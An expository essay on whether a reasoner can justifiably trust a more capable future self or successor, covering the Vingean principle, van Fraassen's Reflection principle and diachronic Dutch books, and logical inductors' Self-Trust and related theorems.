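# Can a reasoner justifiably trust a future self or successor more capable than itself?

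## What would it mean to trust a reasoner more capable than oneself?

The problem of trusting a more capable reasoner arises in epistemology, decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence. A reasoner is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, a committee or a computer program. Real reasoners have limited time and memory, and many expect something better to take over from them. A mathematician who leaves a hard question until tomorrow relies on a later self who will have thought about it longer. An engineer who writes a chess program that plays better than she does may let it choose the moves. A successor is any reasoner that takes over in this way. It may be the same reasoner at a later date, a system the reasoner built, or a stronger system from outside.

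To trust a successor is to defer to it, which means basing one's own beliefs or choices on what it believes or will believe. Deference is easy to justify when one can check all of the successor's work or foresee everything it will do. One can usually do neither with a much more capable successor, so the trust needs some other justification. Much of the formal work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection* that the problem arises even in deciding to think for another minute. A chess player would not take the extra minute if she expected her further thoughts to aim at losing, but she cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be.

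### Beliefs as prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. One old way to interpret that number is as a price. If a share pays one dollar when the claim is true and nothing when it is false, a reasoner with a credence of 50% will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds a theory of mathematical belief on this interpretation.

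Faulty beliefs then lead to losses. Suppose a reasoner prices both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" at 60 cents. Someone who sells it one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

A trader is a betting strategy that a computer could carry out, using the prices so far to produce orders to buy and sell each day. It exploits the reasoner if its winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. The rain trader does this by repeating its trades every day. A trader can also exploit a reasoner without relying on a contradiction. For example, suppose a reasoner charges 30 cents for each claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". Sevens turn up in about one digit in ten, so even a trader that can't predict any individual digit can gain about 20 cents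 per share on average by selling these claims, provided it keeps its stakes small enough to survive a run of sevens.

A bounded trader has limited computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues allow traders whose running time on day n is polynomial in n, so it may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ. On day 100, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number of steps. These traders make up the trader class, and a logical inductor is a sequence of prices for mathematical claims that none of them can exploit.

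### Facts that more computation would settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that reasoning alone could settle. Few people can say at once whether 8,051 is prime, for example, and no observation of the world would help them, but a few minutes of trial division show that it is 83 times 97. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, which takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. A reasoner can know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

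Standard probability theory does not allow this state of mind. It requires that if one claim implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any truth implies every mathematical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

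Dutch books have the same problem. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct a sure loss for it, so only a logically omniscient reasoner, one that knows every consequence of its beliefs, could be safe from all Dutch books. This is the reason for limiting the traders. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of reasoners that are smaller than the world they live in, describes the limit as allowing only bets that rest on quickly computable facts. A finite reasoner can meet that weaker standard, but it is then safe only from opponents within the limit.

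### Four ways to be more capable

A successor may use the same method on the same hypotheses and differ only in having more evidence. This is the mildest case, since the earlier reasoner can in principle list what the successor might observe and work out what the successor should conclude from each observation.

The more capable reasoner may have had more computing time. Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* uses factorisation to argue for trust in this case. Someone who does not know the factors of a large number can still justifiably prefer a set of probabilities to their own guesses if the procedure for producing it includes running an accurate factoring algorithm. They know what the procedure does and lack only its output.

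A successor with a richer set of hypotheses or concepts is harder to assess. Suppose a reasoner whose only model is a fair coin predicts the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. It gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, and half the digits are 1s, so it is calibrated (things it gives a 50% chance happen 50% of the time) and its record shows no error on average. A successor with the concept of alternating digits predicts every digit correctly, but the earlier reasoner cannot even formulate the successor's claim until someone supplies that concept. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a research proposal, Demski objects that earlier formal work assumed that people and an AI system share a stock of concepts.

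Finally, the successor may use a better method, which is different from having more time. A person with enough paper could carry out by hand every step of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI and mathematics, argues from this that Deep Blue is only faster than people. But the person would be following a method that someone else had supplied, and without it the extra time might not have helped.

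A different method need not be better, either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than people but still surprises them, because it searches among options they find hard to handle. Being baffled by a reasoner is therefore poor evidence of its ability. Real successors tend to combine several of these advantages, and a reason to trust a successor with more computing time may not justify trusting one that also uses an unfamiliar method.

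### Beliefs and choices

Trusting a reasoner's beliefs requires that it be accurate on the question at hand. Trusting its choices also requires that it aim at what one wants. For example, Kasparov could reasonably have treated Deep Blue's evaluation of who was ahead as good evidence, but he could not reasonably have let a program designed to beat him choose his moves.

Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent with long-term plans has to rely on its future goals as well as its future reasoning. They add that someone who builds a separate agent faces the question of goals more directly than someone who relies on a future self. Malice is only part of the worry, because the builder often cannot specify exactly what they want, and nobody has yet defined precisely what the absence of malice would be. The successor may also struggle to understand what its builder wants. An adult who tries to serve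 a toddler's goals may find that the toddler frames them in concepts that make no sense, and that with the right questions the toddler will seem to want almost anything. Better concepts should make the successor's beliefs more trustworthy, but they can also make it harder for the successor to serve its builder's goals faithfully.

### The Vingean principle

Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So when its programmers built something that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves, though they still expected it to win. Soares and Fallenstein generalize this to an agent that builds a smarter successor. The agent cannot simply check what the successor would do in every situation, because an agent able to do that would already be as smart as the successor. They credit the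 name "Vingean principle" for this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who took it from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. By this principle, an account of trust in a smarter agent must not require predicting exactly what that agent will think or do.

*Vingean uncertainty*, another encyclopedia entry, uses an imaginary chess player to make the resulting state of mind precise. Suppose an observer assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's next move. If there are twenty legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each of them 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. On each turn she assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that the move has a strength she missed, while the same move from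 RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Only a reasoner with limited computing power can be in this position, because one that could trace every consequence of its beliefs would know Deep Blue's moves.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, states that expected utility maximization, the standard theory of rational choice, fails to reflect the Vingean principle. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, for a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy that self will follow, so the theory cannot represent trust without prediction. People routinely trust their future selves without predicting exactly what they will do, as when a driver plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to her later self.

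The principle has limits. In noughts and crosses, a competent player already knows the best reply to every move, so a stronger player cannot surprise them with a better one. The confidence in Deep Blue also depended on its programmers knowing how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was playing to win. A reasoner that does not understand its successor's design needs another basis for that belief.

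### When the truth lies outside every hypothesis

Wherever the belief comes from, it is a hypothesis about the successor, and a limited reasoner may have no true hypothesis to choose. Theorists call a situation realizable if the truth is among the hypotheses that the reasoner can represent or run, and non-realizable otherwise. Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* illustrates the non-realizable case with a Bayesian watching someone toss a fair coin. A Bayesian starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. This one considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads a third of the time or that it lands heads two-thirds of the time.

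She starts with even odds. Let d be the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2^d to 1. A lead of five for either side makes her 97% sure of the coin that favours that side. With a fair coin, the lead keeps changing sides forever, but its typical size grows with the number of tosses, so she tends to become more confident without ever settling on one answer. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96% chance that one side leads by at least six, which makes her more than 98% sure that the coin is biased towards that side, even though it is fair.

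She still does well by one standard, which gives a forecaster a penalty at each toss equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Demski and Garrabrant explain why a Bayesian's total penalty can never exceed that of any hypothesis on her list by more than minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting probability. Here that is one unit, so she stays within one unit of the better of her two coins however long the tossing goes on. But someone who says "50%" every time beats both coins by about 0.085 units a toss. After 10,000 tosses the Bayesian is typically some 800 units behind that forecaster, and the gap keeps growing.

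Her guarantee is only that she will do about as well as the best method in a fixed class. It doesn't ensure that her forecasts track the truth unless the class contains something close to the truth. Demski points out that she would do better to break Bayes' rule and keep her odds even, which would give her the correct 50% forecast every time, or better still to add the fair coin to her list.

The gap is wider for choices than for forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs every environment that a computer program could generate. Its forecasts stay close to those of any computable predictor even if the world is not computable, but all known proofs that it acts well assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

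A limited reasoner normally faces non-realizability, meaning that none of its hypotheses is fully correct. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so a reasoner that must compute its beliefs about mathematics starts in this position. A much stronger successor poses the same difficulty, because the present reasoner cannot run the successor's exact reasoning.

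Betting can correct particular errors. A trader could steadily take the Bayesian's money by selling shares in heads whenever she priced them above 50 cents and buying whenever she priced them below. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit must therefore give up the swings. This makes the logical inductor attractive, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices come to reflect more trust in its future beliefs than in its present ones. But the guarantee covers only traders that the present reasoner could run for itself, and the published algorithm sets its prices by running them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a tighter limit on computing time would yield a "dumber" inductor that meets the same kind of criterion. If the successor out-thinks every trader in the class, it might make mistakes that none of them could spot or profit from. It is unclear why an argument that uses only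 these traders should support trust in a reasoner more capable than any of them.

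## Why should a reasoner that cannot be exploited trust its future beliefs?

Philosophers had a betting argument for trusting one's future beliefs long before anyone applied it to computer programs. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection. It requires one's credence in a claim today, given that one's later credence in it will be r, to be r. In symbols, P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r for any claim A, where P₀ stands for today's credences and P₁ for the later ones.

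For example, if a forecaster supposes that by tomorrow she will be 80% confident of rain on Saturday, Reflection requires her to be 80% confident of rain under that supposition. She has to treat her later self as an expert, but she doesn't have to know what she will think tomorrow, so Reflection is compatible with the Vingean principle.

### The bets against someone who violates Reflection

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Briggs (2009) sets out the bets in *Distorted Reflection*. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow, but thinks that if she does become that confident, the chance of rain is only 60%. An imaginary opponent, called a bookie, can profit from the difference.

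Today the bookie pays her 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. They agree to cancel the sale if her credence tomorrow is not 80%. She considers 60 cents a fair price for this conditional bet. The bookie also buys a second bet, which pays him 20 cents if her credence tomorrow is not 80%. She thinks there is a 50% chance of that, so she sells him the bet for 10 cents.

If she is 80% confident tomorrow, the bookie sells the rain share back to her for 80 cents, which she now considers fair. He makes 20 cents on the share and loses the 10 cents he paid for the side bet, whether or not it rains. If she has any other credence, they cancel the conditional bet and he collects 20 cents on the side bet that cost him 10. The table gives his gains in cents.

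| | She is 80% confident and it rains | She is 80% confident and it stays dry | She has some other credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet at 60 cents | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Side bet of 20 cents | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Resale at 80 cents | −20 | +80 | no sale |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

In general, if she gives probability d to having credence r tomorrow, and gives the claim probability n conditional on that, the bookie gains d × (r − n). Here that is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 cents per share. If n is greater than r, he reverses every bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out that version. He only needs to know her prices on the two days, so he doesn't have to predict the weather or her credence. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book because the bets take place at different times.

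### Today's credence as an average of tomorrow's

A Bayesian who updates by conditioning satisfies Reflection automatically. When she learns some evidence E, her new credence in A is the credence she already had in A given E. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives an example in which someone has a credence of 0.5 in an event F. If she learns tomorrow that F happened, her credence in another event will be 0.6, and if she learns that it didn't, her credence will be 0.2. By the rules of probability, her credence in that other event today must be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the average of tomorrow's possible credences weighted by their probabilities. So she can expect her credence to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

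The full principle follows in a similar way. Suppose the forecaster will see one of several weather maps tomorrow, only two of which would make her 80% confident of rain. Since she updates by conditioning, her current probability of rain given each of those two maps must already be 80%. Her current probability of rain given that she will be 80% confident is an average of those two probabilities, so it is also 80%. Briggs proves the general result, called Qualified Reflection, for someone who is certain that she will update by conditioning and that whatever she learns will be true.

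The forecaster who gives rain only a 60% chance must therefore doubt one of these things. Such doubts are often reasonable, as when someone expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly, or to forget what she had for dinner.

Briggs proposes a correction for these cases, called Distorted Reflection. You start with your later credence r and subtract the amount by which you expect it to exceed what the evidence will support. The forecaster expects to overshoot by 0.2, so she corrects 0.8 to 0.6. In another of Briggs's examples, a magician named Persi reports how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he is guessing, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. His report has a 95% chance of being correct, so you expect to overshoot by 0.05. Today, your credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95.

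The correction follows from the rules of probability alone, so it is always valid. But to apply it, a reasoner must know what credence each possible body of evidence would justify, which is easy with Persi but hard with a successor whose reasoning the reasoner can't reproduce.

### Is the forecaster irrational?

If the forecaster's doubts are reasonable, it is puzzling that they cost her money. Briggs answers that a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or mere self-doubt, and offers a test to distinguish them. The test is to hold fixed the bets that a person's actual credences support and work out how they would pay in other possible worlds, including those where her credences differ.

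Suppose that the forecaster's credence tomorrow is not 80%, so the resale never happens. Her two bets from today would have paid her 70 cents in a world where she became 80% confident and it stayed dry. Because the bets don't lose in every possible world, Briggs counts her as self-doubting. Similar bets against someone who plans to update other than by conditioning do lose in every world, which Briggs counts as true incoherence.

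The philosopher Anna Mahtani objects to this test, and Rescorla accepts her objection in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose the forecaster will know exactly what her credence is tomorrow, whatever it turns out to be. She then fails the test for violating Reflection, although she has just as much reason as before to expect overconfidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no satisfactory way to separate the Dutch books that reveal real inconsistency from the rest. It also describes a more modest view, which Simon Huttegger defends. On this view, the loss shows a departure from an ideal, but in bad circumstances that departure may still be the most reasonable option.

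That view fits the forecaster. She loses because she will pay 80 cents tomorrow for a share she now thinks will be worth 60. She could protect herself from this bookie by raising today's conditional credence to 80%, but if she is right that she will be overconfident, today's credence would then be too high as well.

### What the argument assumes

Van Fraassen's argument assumes that the reasoner knows its own credences and every logical consequence of its beliefs, and that the bookie knows no more than the reasoner does.

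Rescorla disputes the assumption that the forecaster knows her own credences. The bookie has to resell the share exactly when she is 80% confident. If he fails to notice that she is, and it stays dry, she keeps her 70 cents, so his profit is no longer guaranteed. A defender of the argument might reply that she knows her own credences, and that it is fair to let the bookie know what she knows. Rescorla answers that people are often wrong about what they believe. For example, a defence lawyer who is privately confident of his client's guilt may convince himself that he isn't confident.

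Rescorla also proves a more general result. Suppose a person's credences obey the probability rules and she always conditions on whatever she becomes certain of, but she and the bookie might both become certain of the same falsehood. Then no series of bets can guarantee her a loss, even if she violates Reflection. For instance, the forecaster might become certain, wrongly, that her new credence in rain is 80%. When she conditions on this, her credence becomes 60%, so she refuses to buy the share back for 80 cents. Avoiding the loss this way depends on her being wrong about her new credence. Rescorla proves that if she always learns the truth about it and conditions on that truth, she must satisfy Reflection.

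Zollman and Dorst examine how long such violations can last. They imagine someone who knows that she will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, and will keep a credence of 0.5 in heads if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5 today, but she expects it to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 tomorrow.

She could correct this tomorrow by noticing that she is still unsure and inferring tails. If she doesn't, one explanation is instability: she starts to take seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and left her unsure. Zollman and Dorst show that a bookie can exploit this instability under every betting arrangement they consider. The other explanation is that she can't tell what her credence is.

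In that case the result depends on the arrangement. Suppose she has to post her prices each day. The bookie buys a share in heads today for 50 cents. If her price tomorrow is $1, he keeps the share and collects $1 when the coin turns out to be heads. If her price is still 50 cents, he sells her two shares at that price, and they turn out to be worthless. He gains 50 cents either way.

But she can see her own prices too. When she is about to post 50 cents again, she can infer that the coin landed tails and correct the price. She then no longer violates Reflection. If the bookie has to fix all his offers in advance, he can't exploit her even if she never corrects herself. She would also do at least as well by leaving any decision to her later self as by making it now. This is a weaker form of deference than Reflection, and Total Trust is the principle that defines it precisely.

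Zollman and Dorst conclude that failures of self-knowledge can produce lasting violations only if something keeps people from learning their credences by watching what they do. Random noise between belief and action might prevent this learning. For example, someone who is 40% confident of a claim might accept an even bet on it by mistake, and the bet would then be poor evidence of what she believed. This worry is realistic for people but less serious for a program that posts its prices where it can read them, so van Fraassen's argument has more force for such a program, provided its other assumptions hold.

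The bookie's knowledge matters because anyone can lose money to an opponent with inside information. If the bookie has already seen how the coin landed, we learn nothing about the other person's rationality when he wins. Zollman and Dorst extend the condition to computing power. If a reasoner can't solve a class of very hard computational problems, losing money to a bookie who can is only weak evidence that it is irrational.

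### Changing one's mind by thinking

The assumption about logical consequences causes the most trouble for a reasoner that expects to think for longer. A perfect Bayesian already gives no credence to the claim that 8,051 is prime, and conditioning can never raise a credence of zero. She satisfies Reflection on this question only because more thought could not teach her anything.

A real reasoner might start out 30% confident that 8,051 is prime and drop to zero by trial division, without any new observation. Even if "83 divides 8,051" counts as an observation, a perfect Bayesian would have been certain of it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that an intermediate credence in a mathematical claim can be the reasonable response to incomplete evidence.

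The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed radical probabilism, which drops the demand that every change of mind be an update on an observation. His original concern was uncertain evidence. Suppose that a glimpse in dim light makes someone 80% confident that a scarf is red. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is her sister's if it is red, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average, so her new credence that it is her sister's is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and she reaches it without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey did not require even this rule, since the glimpse might also change her mind about how likely a red scarf is to be her sister's.

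Demski adopts the view mainly because it allows thinking to change a person's credences. For example, a quick heuristic might raise someone's credence that a large number is prime to 95% without giving her any new certainty to condition on.

The betting argument for conditioning counts against such changes only when they are planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bookie can guarantee his profit only if the reasoner has settled in advance on a way of responding to the evidence other than conditioning. People often have no such plan. A mathematician may not know what she would conclude from a surprising proof until she has had time to study it.

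Among other constraints, radical probabilism still requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences one expects to have later. Suppose a reasoner prices a share at 50 cents but expects the price to average 60 cents tomorrow. A bookie buys the share for 50 cents and sells the reasoner, for 60 cents, a promise to pay it tomorrow's share price. The next day he sells the share back and uses the proceeds to keep the promise. He ends up 10 cents ahead without needing to know how the reasoner will change its mind.

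Credences must also converge. If a price falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often, a bookie can buy a share whenever the price is below 40 cents and sell it once the price is above 60. He never risks more than 40 cents on a share and makes at least 20 cents each time, so his winnings grow without limit.

On Demski's interpretation, a reasoner should trust the results of a process of thought that it considers sound, not whatever it comes to believe. Beliefs caused by a blow to the head or a corrupted memory would not qualify. He considers this a sensible reading of the view but concedes that its axioms do not require it.

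Van Fraassen's bets also don't settle whether a reasoner should trust a later self that has merely thought for longer. They are a fair test only if the bookie knows no more than the reasoner, which traditionally means that he knows its present credences but not its future ones. But if no new evidence is coming, tomorrow's credences follow from the reasoner's program and its present state, so a bookie with the same information and a faster computer could work them out tonight. If he found that a share the reasoner prices at 50 cents today would be priced at 90 cents tomorrow, he could buy it now and resell it at a profit, without knowing any extra facts about the world. It would not help to bar him from using anything that follows from what the reasoner already knows, because then he could not calculate even the simplest bet. Demski concludes that the traditional condition makes no sense when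 the uncertainty is about logic. The alternative is to limit how much the bookie can compute, as Garrabrant and colleagues do with their polynomial-time traders.

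## Does the argument survive when the later self out-reasons every trader?

Limiting the traders to polynomial time seems to weaken the betting argument in the case where a limited reasoner needs it. A logical inductor's later self will have had far more time than any trader has today, so it may reach conclusions that none of them could foresee. It is not obvious how a trader could profit if the inductor ignored those conclusions.

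A trader can exploit an inductor's underpricing without predicting its later prices or following the reasoning behind them. If the inductor keeps pricing claims of some kind below the average price it posts for them a million days later, the trader can buy shares, wait, and sell them back at whatever price the inductor then posts. The trader can repeat this forever, provided it limits how many shares it holds at once. Van Fraassen's bookie worked the same way, because he learned the forecaster's new credence only once she had it.

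### How long the trader can wait

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the wait with a deferral function, a rule f that assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n), which is a much looser limit than polynomial in n. This condition lets a trader recognise the right day when it comes, without needing to know the date when it opens its position. On day m, the trader uses its permitted steps to compute f for each earlier day, and closes its position from any day n for which f(n) = m.

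The wait can therefore be very long. The function f(n) = 2^(2^n) meets the condition, because in binary its value is a 1 followed by 2^n zeros, which takes far fewer than 2^(2^n) steps to write down. It sends day 3 to day 256, day 5 to day 4,294,967,296, and day 10 to a day whose number has 309 digits. f can also grow even faster. For any computable function g, f(n) can be n plus g(n) plus the number of steps it takes to compute g(n).

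Garrabrant and colleagues' Self-Trust theorem shows that an inductor comes to satisfy a version of Reflection for every deferral function. Conditional on its price for the nth claim on a list being above p on day f(n), the inductor values that claim on day n at no less than p, with an error that approaches zero as n grows.

For example, let the nth claim be that digit number 2^n of π is a 7. On day 30, the claim is about digit 1,073,741,824. If the digits have no pattern that a polynomial-time trader could use, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n settles near 10 cents. By day 2^(2^n) the digit is easy to compute, so the price is close to either $1 or zero. The inductor's price today, conditional on the later price being above 95 cents, is about 95 cents or more, even though its unconditional price today is about 10 cents.

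### A stronger inductor inside a weaker one

The later self in this example has had more time, and a theorem in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* gives a precise sense in which that can make it a better reasoner. Suppose we take any inductor that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, and keep only the prices it posts on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n). If we renumber these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, no exponential-time trader can exploit the new sequence.

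An exponential-time trader may take up to c·2^(n^c) steps on day n, for some constant c.

To prove the theorem, suppose some exponential-time trader exploits the new sequence. We can then build a copycat that trades in the original market. It does nothing except on days of the form 2^(2^n), when it runs the other trader's program for day n and places the same orders. If those orders depend on the new sequence's prices for day k, the copycat uses the original market's prices for day 2^(2^k). It therefore buys and sells the same shares at the same prices.

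The copycat has enough time to do this. On day N = 2^(2^n), it runs a program that takes at most c·2^(n^c) steps. Once n is large enough, n^c is smaller than 2^n, so the program takes fewer than c·N steps. For instance, a program that takes 2^(n³) steps needs 2^1000 steps for its day 10, and the copycat runs it on day 2^1024. The copycat is thus a polynomial-time trader, although the trader it copies is not.

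The copycat's profits must also count as exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. On the copycat's idle days its holdings stay the same, and new theorems can only rule out more assignments, so no new values appear. The copycat's values are therefore bounded below but not above, like those of the trader it copies. The copycat is then a polynomial-time trader that exploits the original inductor, which contradicts the starting assumption.

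The proof needs the days to be this far apart. If we kept days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the copycat would have to run a program that takes 2^(n²) steps on day N = 2^n. That is N^n steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in N.

The converse of the theorem fails. Even if no exponential-time trader can exploit the prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, a very simple trader could exploit the prices on the days between them. For example, the price of a claim might jump between $0 and $1 every day from day 17 to day 255, and again from day 257 to day 65,535.

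Since 2^(2^n) is a deferral function, Self-Trust applies to exactly the days the theorem selects. On day n, the inductor defers to the price it will post on day 2^(2^n), and that price belongs to a sequence that no exponential-time trader can exploit. This conclusion is a new deduction, since neither source combines the two theorems. It means an argument using only polynomial-time traders can support deference to a later self that withstands much stronger traders. Both theorems are asymptotic, so neither guarantees anything about the prices on a particular day.

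The same proof works for still slower traders if the days are further apart, but no computable choice of days protects against every computer program. For example, a claim could be true exactly when the inductor's price for it on day n is below 50 cents. A trader with enough time to run the inductor's program can compute that price in advance. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader buys a share that will pay $1, and otherwise it sells a share that will pay nothing. It gains at least 50 cents either way.

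### What the argument needs

The trader has to be able to sell at the later price, so the later beliefs must be prices in the same market. The trader can't sell at another inductor's prices, even if both inductors reason from the same axioms. The paper *the set of logical inductors is not convex* constructs a pair of inductors to show how far apart two inductors' prices can stay. No trader with enough time to run the first inductor can exploit the second.

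The two inductors price the self-referring claims just described differently. On day n, the first inductor's price for the nth claim is close to 50 cents, because traders would push it back if it moved clearly away from that. The second inductor's price is close to $1 if the claim is true and close to zero if it is false, because its traders can compute the first inductor's price.

Even the average of the two price sequences is not an inductor. It is near 75 cents for the true claims and near 25 cents for the false ones, so a quick trader could tell from the price which claims are true and profit. The first inductor might still come to rely on the second because of its track record. But no trader can force it to by holding a share and reselling it, because traders in the first inductor's market cannot trade at the second's prices.

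Today's reasoner must also be able to write down the questions on which it will defer. Self-Trust covers a list of claims only if a program can produce the nth claim in time polynomial in n. The claims can still refer to numbers that nobody has computed. The inductor can form beliefs about "the price on day f(n)" by writing out the definition of f, however long f(n) would take to compute. But the theorem doesn't help with a question that only the later self has the concepts to formulate.

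### Trusting stronger axioms

A successor might also reason from stronger axioms. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard set for set theory, is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself if it is consistent, and it follows that it cannot prove it about ZFC either. An inductor over Peano arithmetic, which receives only the theorems of Peano arithmetic as they are proved, might therefore seem unable to judge whether ZFC is safe to use.

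Let f be any computable function, and let the nth claim be that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from ZFC. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n increases, however fast f grows.

Each of these claims concerns a finite number of possible proofs, so an exhaustive check in Peano arithmetic can establish it, although this may take an absurdly long time. A trader can profit from any price that stays too low, without using any set theory, by buying shares and waiting for the theorem to appear.

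A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would also pass this test. But the inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories early. If a program can quickly write out a list of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

The inductor never becomes certain that ZFC is consistent, a claim that covers proofs of every length and that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of such a claim must converge to something strictly between zero and $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total, but its shares could be worth any amount if the claim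 were true, which Peano arithmetic never rules out. A similar strategy with the opposite claim keeps the price from converging to $1. The inductor's confidence in the consistency of Peano arithmetic itself is bounded in the same way, and it need not be high.

A consistent theory can also prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" added. An inductor will come to expect no contradiction from the enlarged theory within any computable length, but it should not believe everything the theory proves. This result therefore gives less than Self-Trust does. The inductor learns that a stronger system will not contradict itself, but it would need more than that to adopt the system's conclusions.

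### Deferring to the limit of one's own beliefs

An inductor's price for each claim converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities. These are what the reasoner would believe after unlimited thought. Self-Trust applies only to days that a program can calculate, so it does not extend to the limiting prices, even though they might seem to deserve more deference than the prices of any particular day.

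The reasoner can't get around this by deferring to a day when its prices have nearly settled. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate such a day in general. Suppose a program could find, for any provable claim and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test whether any claim is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin at which the price is still too low after the calculated day. If the claim is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to less than $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide in general whether a claim is provable.

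Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some inductor over Peano arithmetic could still trust its limiting prices. He sets two conditions. Peano arithmetic must prove that the limiting price of every claim exists, and the inductor's price today must approach the value it expects the limiting price to have. The first condition is already a problem, because the standard proof that prices converge assumes the axioms are consistent.

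Garrabrant describes a simple repair that fails. It adds an instruction to the inductor's program that sets every price to zero forever if the axioms turn out to be contradictory. The program will never carry out this instruction, but Peano arithmetic can now prove that a limit exists in either case. The price of a trivial truth approaches $1, but the inductor expects the limiting price to be $1 if the axioms are consistent and zero otherwise. Its expectation of the limit therefore approaches its limiting credence that the axioms are consistent, which is less than 1.

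A commenter proposed a different repair, in which the program would switch to an arbitrary consistent theory when it met a contradiction. He later marked a step of his proof as false and wrote that the construction seemed broken. He also sketched an argument that, on any day a program can calculate, the inductor expects the same price whether or not it supposes the axioms are consistent. If that is right, doubts about consistency interfere with self-trust only at the limit.

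A second difficulty is that a trader could exploit a reasoner that posted the limiting prices every day, as *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows. Suppose the axioms imply nothing about an endless string of zeros and ones. There are 2^m possibilities for its first m digits, exactly one of which is correct. Their prices must add up to $1, or a trader could make a sure profit, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/2^m dollars. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and a dollar buys at least that many shares in one or more of them.

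The trader goes through all the possibilities for one digit, then for two, and so on. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and spends $1 on the next possibility. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. But if the digits follow the string formed by choosing the cheaper next digit at every step, its shares are occasionally worth arbitrarily large amounts. Since the axioms never rule this string out, the trader meets the definition of exploitation.

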